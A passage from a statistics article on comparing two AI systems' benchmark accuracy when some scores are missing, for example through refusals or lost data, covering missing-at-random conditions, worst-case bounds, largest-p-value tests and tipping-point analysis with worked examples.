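If only A has missing scores, the evaluator can include B's score among the features, as a clue to the question's difficulty. But if B also has missing scores, the evaluator won't have B's score for some of the questions where it is needed.

There are four patterns: both scores observed, only A's, only B's, or neither. Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen explain that under MAR, the probability of each pattern can depend only on what is observed in that pattern. For example, the probability that only B's score is observed can depend on B's score but not on A's, and the probability that neither is observed can't depend on either score.

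Two systems that lose scores separately can easily break this rule. Suppose A refuses 30% of the questions that B gets wrong and 10% of those that B gets right. If B's scores are all present, A's refusals are MAR given B's score. Now suppose a network failure destroys 10% of B's scores completely at random. Both scores are then missing on 3% of the questions that B got wrong and 1% of those that B got right. The probability of losing both scores depends on B's score, which is itself missing in those cases, so the data are no longer MAR.

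The evaluator can solve this case by first dropping the questions that the network failure affected and then weighting the rest using B's scores. There is no such sequence of steps if each system tends to refuse questions that the other finds hard. *Multiple Imputation for Non-Monotone Missing Not at Random Binary Data* (2023) notes that for patterns like these, it is hard to think of a process that is MAR without also being MCAR.

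The usual software doesn't help much with estimating the weights. Sun and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that if a standard logistic model for the four patterns uses the two scores as predictors, requiring MAR forces all of the scores' effects to zero, which leaves only MCAR. They propose modeling the probability of each incomplete pattern separately, then subtracting the sum of these probabilities from one to get the probability of a complete pair. In small samples, the result can be close to zero or even negative.

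*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) shows that MAR is slightly stricter than necessary. Methods designed for MAR still give valid estimates of overall averages if, for every question, the probabilities of the missingness patterns add up to one when each is calculated using only the scores observed under that pattern. But this condition is also hard to check without strong assumptions about the scores.

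A simpler approach is to weight only by features of the question, such as its topic and length, which the evaluator knows whether or not either system answers. Each question is then either complete or incomplete, so the evaluator doesn't need to distinguish the four patterns. But the weights don't use the scores on half-observed pairs, so they can't correct for differences in difficulty that the recorded features don't capture.

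## What can be concluded without knowing why scores are missing?

An evaluator who doesn't know why a score is missing still knows that it would have been between 0 and 1. They can therefore calculate the gap between the two systems twice, first filling in the missing scores as unfavourably to system A as possible, then as favourably as possible. The gap with no scores missing must lie between the two results.

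*Randomization Inference with Sample Attrition* (Li, Sheng and Yu, 2025) credits bounds of this kind to a 2000 paper by Horowitz and Manski. The bounds can be wide, and they are sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires a further assumption.

### Worst-case bounds

In the biology example, System A refuses 150 of 1,000 questions and gets 687 of the other 850 right. System B answers all 1,000 and gets 780 right, including 105 of the 150 that A refused.

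| A's answers to the 150 refused questions | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 68.7% | 78.0% | −9.3 points |
| All right | 83.7% | 78.0% | +5.7 points |

The true difference is therefore between −9.3 and +5.7 points. Scoring A's refusals as zero gives the lower figure, so an evaluator who wants to compare ability can treat a result computed this way as the worst case for A.

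The width of the bounds depends only on how many scores are missing. On a single question, D can vary as follows:

| Missing scores | Lowest D | Highest D | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A − B | A − B | 0 |
| Only A's | 0 − B | 1 − B | 1 |
| Only B's | A − 1 | A − 0 | 1 |
| Both | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging the last column over all the questions gives

width = share of A's scores missing + share of B's scores missing

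When only A has missing scores, the width equals the missing share, which is 15 points in the biology example. If each system is missing 5% of its scores, the width is 10 points, whether or not the missing scores are on the same questions.

Using B's scores on the half-observed pairs halves the width of the bounds. Without them, D could be anything from −1 to 1 on each of the 150 refused questions, and the bounds would run from −13.8 to +16.2 points.

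Adding more questions with the same pattern of refusals doesn't narrow the bounds. LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one harness on SpatialBench-Verified, so the bounds there would be about 49 points wide no matter how many questions the benchmark had. A missing attempt widens the bounds less when an evaluator averages several attempts at each question. With ten attempts, one missing attempt widens the range for that question by only 10 points.

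### Adding sampling error

The bounds of −9.3 and +5.7 points are for these 1,000 questions, and a new set would give slightly different bounds. Each bound is an average of 1,000 known numbers, so the usual formula gives its standard error. For the lower bound, a refused question contributes −1 if B got it right and 0 if B got it wrong. If the systems disagree on 20% of the complete pairs, the standard errors are 1.63 points for the lower bound and 1.46 points for the upper bound.

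Extending each bound outwards by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from −12.5 to +8.6 points, which contains the true gap in the wider population at least 95% of the time. When the bounds are many standard errors apart, 1.645 standard errors are enough, which gives an interval from −12.0 to +8.1 points. The smaller multiplier works because the true gap can't be close to both bounds at once, so the interval can realistically miss it on only one side.

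### The largest p-value

The same idea gives a test:

1. Fill in the missing scores in every possible way.
2. Run the paired t-test on all the questions for each filling.
3. Keep the largest p-value, and reject the null hypothesis only if it is 0.05 or less.

One of the fillings consists of the true scores, so the largest p-value is at least as large as the p-value from the full data. The procedure can therefore reject a true null hypothesis only when the t-test on the full data would also reject it, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds regardless of why scores are missing, provided the t-test would be valid on the full data, so questions that come in groups still need clustered standard errors.

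The evaluator can find the largest p-value without trying all 2¹⁵⁰ ways of filling in 150 missing right-or-wrong scores. If zero lies between the bounds, some filling makes the systems tie or nearly tie, so the largest p-value is about 1. If A is ahead even at the lower bound, that bound's filling gives the largest p-value, because changing any of A's missing scores from wrong to right increases t. If B is ahead even at the upper bound, the largest p-value comes from the upper bound's filling. With partial credit, the worst filling still sets every missing score to 0 or 1, but the evaluator has to check more than the two extremes, because a few very large differences can increase the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean.

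The largest-p-value test works in the example where every earlier method failed, in which two systems are equally good but half of A's wrong answers are missing. With 150 of A's 1,000 scores missing, the bounds run from 0 to +15 points. The true gap is at the lower bound because A got all the missing questions wrong, and the test gives a false positive about 2.5% of the time.

### What the guarantee costs

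In the first worked example, A is 74% accurate, B is 70% accurate, and p is about 0.005. If 10 of A's 1,000 scores go missing at random, the largest p-value is typically about 0.02. With 20 missing it is about 0.08, and the result is no longer significant.

The chance of detecting a true four-point lead falls quickly:

| Share of A's scores missing | Expected lead in the worst filling | Chance of detection |
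|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 points | 81% |
| 1% | 3.3 points | 63% |
| 2% | 2.5 points | 41% |
| 5% | 0.3 points | 4% |

With 5% of scores missing, the complete-pairs test would still detect the lead 79% of the time. It would also be valid, because these scores are missing completely at random (MCAR). The largest-p-value test doesn't rely on this. If both systems were 70% accurate, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the largest-p-value test's false-positive rate with 5% missing would be about 0.1%, far below the permitted 5%.

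Filling in the missing scores as unfavourably to A as possible lowers A's lead by the share of scores missing multiplied by A's true accuracy on those questions. If 5% of scores are missing and A's true accuracy on those questions is 74%, the lead falls by 3.7 percentage points. If this reduction is greater than A's true lead, the chance of detecting the lead shrinks towards zero as questions are added.

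Zeng, Adams and Bodenham (2024), in *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data*, describe a permutation test that compares two independent samples and looks for any difference between their distributions, not just between their averages. To allow for missing values, they compare the lowest possible value of the actual statistic with the highest possible value of each shuffled one, so the p-value can't be smaller than the one from the full data. They report good power in simulations, typically with 5% to 10% of the data missing.

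They also show that when as little as 5% of the data is missing not at random (MNAR), dropping or imputing the missing values can push the false-positive rate towards 100% as the samples grow. The paired tests they cite all assume that data is missing completely at random (MCAR). An evaluator can instead use the largest p-value the paired t-test could give across all possible values of the missing scores. With 5% of scores missing, this approach can still detect a difference between the systems, but only if the gap between them is large enough.

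### Testing for no effect on anyone

Li and colleagues apply the largest-p-value idea to randomized experiments, in which each participant gets one of two treatments. Their null hypothesis is that the choice of treatment makes no difference to anyone's outcome. With complete data, a researcher can test this by reshuffling the treatment labels, but when outcomes are missing, some of the values used in the test are unknown.

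Trying every possible set of missing values is usually impractical, because each set changes both the test statistic and the distribution the researcher compares it with. Li and colleagues avoid this by ranking all the outcomes, breaking ties at random, and adding up the ranks in the treated group. When group labels are reshuffled, the distribution of this sum depends only on the sizes of the two groups. To test whether the treatment raises outcomes, the researcher needs only the smallest possible rank sum, which comes from ranking the missing treated outcomes lowest and the missing control outcomes highest. This gives the largest p-value in a single calculation, even for outcomes with no upper or lower limit, such as costs.

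Li and colleagues' test allows outcomes to be MNAR and allows the treatment itself to affect which ones are missing. Heng and colleagues note that an exact test is impossible in that situation without further strong assumptions. Li and colleagues' test remains valid because it is designed to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, not exactly at 5%. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (2026) proves that reshuffling is exact for experiments on pairs, at any sample size and any rate of missing outcomes, but that result also requires missingness to be unrelated to the treatment once the outcomes are taken into account. This condition fails when only one system has a safety classifier.

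Stronger assumptions give a more powerful test. One such assumption is that the treatment can only make outcomes more likely to be recorded, or only less likely. The test statistic can then combine each outcome with an indicator of whether it was recorded. In the May 2026 revision of the paper, Li and colleagues also test whether every individual effect stays within a chosen limit, and provide an R package.

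Their method applies directly if a developer sends each live request to A or B at random, but not if the evaluation is paired. In a paired evaluation, both systems answer every question, so a single disagreement disproves the hypothesis that their scores are always the same. A more useful null hypothesis is that on every question, A and B have the same chance of being right. With no scores missing, each D would then be as likely to be 1 as −1, so the sign-flip test would be valid. By the same reasoning as before, the largest sign-flip p-value over all fillings is valid too. In the worked example with 10 missing scores, it is about 0.025. Unlike the earlier symmetry argument for the complete-pairs test, this argument holds even if the two systems lose scores for completely different reasons.

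### Missing scores as a mechanism

Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, show that the same null hypothesis can be addressed with a test designed for another purpose, which is to check whether a treatment affects an outcome only through one intermediate step. In their main example, Saudi men learned that other men were more open to women working than they had thought, and more of their wives later applied for jobs. Kwon and Roth ask whether more wives applied only because more of the men signed them up for a job-search service.

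When some outcomes are missing, a treatment can affect the data by changing which outcomes are recorded. If it changes nobody's true outcome, this is the only way it can affect the data, which limits how much the recorded data can differ between the two groups.

Suppose a developer splits live requests at random between A and B. Every request sent to B gets a score, and 70% are scored as right. Only 85% of A's requests get a score, and 72% of all A's requests are scored as right. If the choice of system made no difference to whether any answer was right, A's share could exceed B's only by chance, because none of B's scores are missing. With enough requests to rule out chance, 72% against 70% disproves this null hypothesis, whatever caused A's missing scores. The worst-case bounds lead to the same conclusion, because they put A's accuracy between 72% and 87%, above B's 70%.

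Kwon and Roth's method also gives a minimum for how often the choice of system changes the result. Here, that minimum is 2/85, or 2.4%, of the requests that would get a score from either system.

Chang and Yu (2026), in *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect*, study the treatment effect only among participants whose outcomes would be observed under either treatment. They assume that the treatment affects recording in only one direction. Even then, the researcher can't tell exactly who belongs to this group, so the test uses the largest p-value over all possible memberships. It can first exclude memberships that would make the two treatment groups implausibly unbalanced. In a paired evaluation, the corresponding group is the set of questions that both systems answer, which the evaluator can see directly.

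### Are the extremes plausible?

One objection to worst-case bounds is that the worst case rarely happens. *AMEL*, the experiment on how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, reports this objection along with bounds for the 7.09% of its responses that had no readable yes or no. The main result was an effect size of −0.17, which is the average shift in the models' judgments divided by its standard deviation. Filling in the missing answers to make the effect as small as possible gave −0.025, and filling them in to make it as large as possible gave −0.32.

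The author considers both extremes implausible because each would require every unreadable response to push the result in the same direction. The author concludes that the direction of the effect is secure, but not its size. Many of the unreadable responses had the form "This depends on ...", and two of the twelve models produced about two thirds of them. Leaving out one of those two, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't change the effect size of −0.17.

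The direction of the effect is a little less certain than that suggests. The t statistic for the −0.025 estimate is −2.33, but it treats 8,387 results from only 63 test items as independent. The paper's clustered confidence interval for the main estimate extends 0.04 on either side, and an interval that wide around −0.025 would include zero. Still, the missing answers would have to move the estimate roughly 90% of the way from its main value to the extreme before such an interval reached zero, which supports the author's view that an effect exists.

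### Finding the tipping point

This kind of calculation is a tipping-point analysis. The evaluator works out how the missing scores would have to turn out for the conclusion to change, and then judges whether that is plausible. If only A has missing scores, the gap is zero when

A's accuracy on the missing questions = B's accuracy on them − (sum of D on complete pairs / number of missing questions)

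In the biology example, B is right on 70% of the refused questions, and the differences on the complete pairs add up to 12. The tipping point is 70% − 12/150, or 62%. A is ahead overall only if it would have got more than 62% of the refused questions right.

A got 31 of its 50 scored biology questions right, which is also 62%, so the evaluator has no good reason to think that either system is ahead. The evaluator can also find the tipping points for statistical significance by assuming that, on the refused questions, whether A would have been right is unrelated to whether B was. Under the t-test, A would then be significantly ahead if its accuracy on those questions were above about 82%, and B would be if A's accuracy were below about 41%. A 95% interval for A's biology accuracy, based on the 50 scored questions, runs from about 49% to 75%, which is between these tipping points. So if the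 refused questions resemble the answered ones, neither system is likely to have a significant lead.

The evaluator can also narrow the bounds by judging which accuracies on the refused questions are plausible. If A's accuracy on those questions is between 40% and 80%, the gap is between −3.3 and +2.7 points. MIRROR likewise obtained its widest range for the benefit of external control by limiting how unusual the missing answers could be.

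These judgments still require knowing why the scores are missing. When half of A's wrong answers are missing and the systems are equally good, the tipping point is 70% − 105/150, or 0%. An evaluator who expected the missing answers to resemble the observed ones would dismiss 0% as absurd and mistakenly declare A better. For tasks that ran out of memory, 0% is plausible if Segato is right that most of them would have failed anyway.

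Refusals can be close to the opposite extreme. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.6% with refusals counted as wrong, against 94.1% for Mythos 5. Fable refused at most 44.4% of the questions, so if the two do equally well on the questions Fable answers, the model would have got at least 87% of the refused ones right. Scoring each refusal at 50%, as a compromise between the extremes, would have underestimated the model by at least 16 points.
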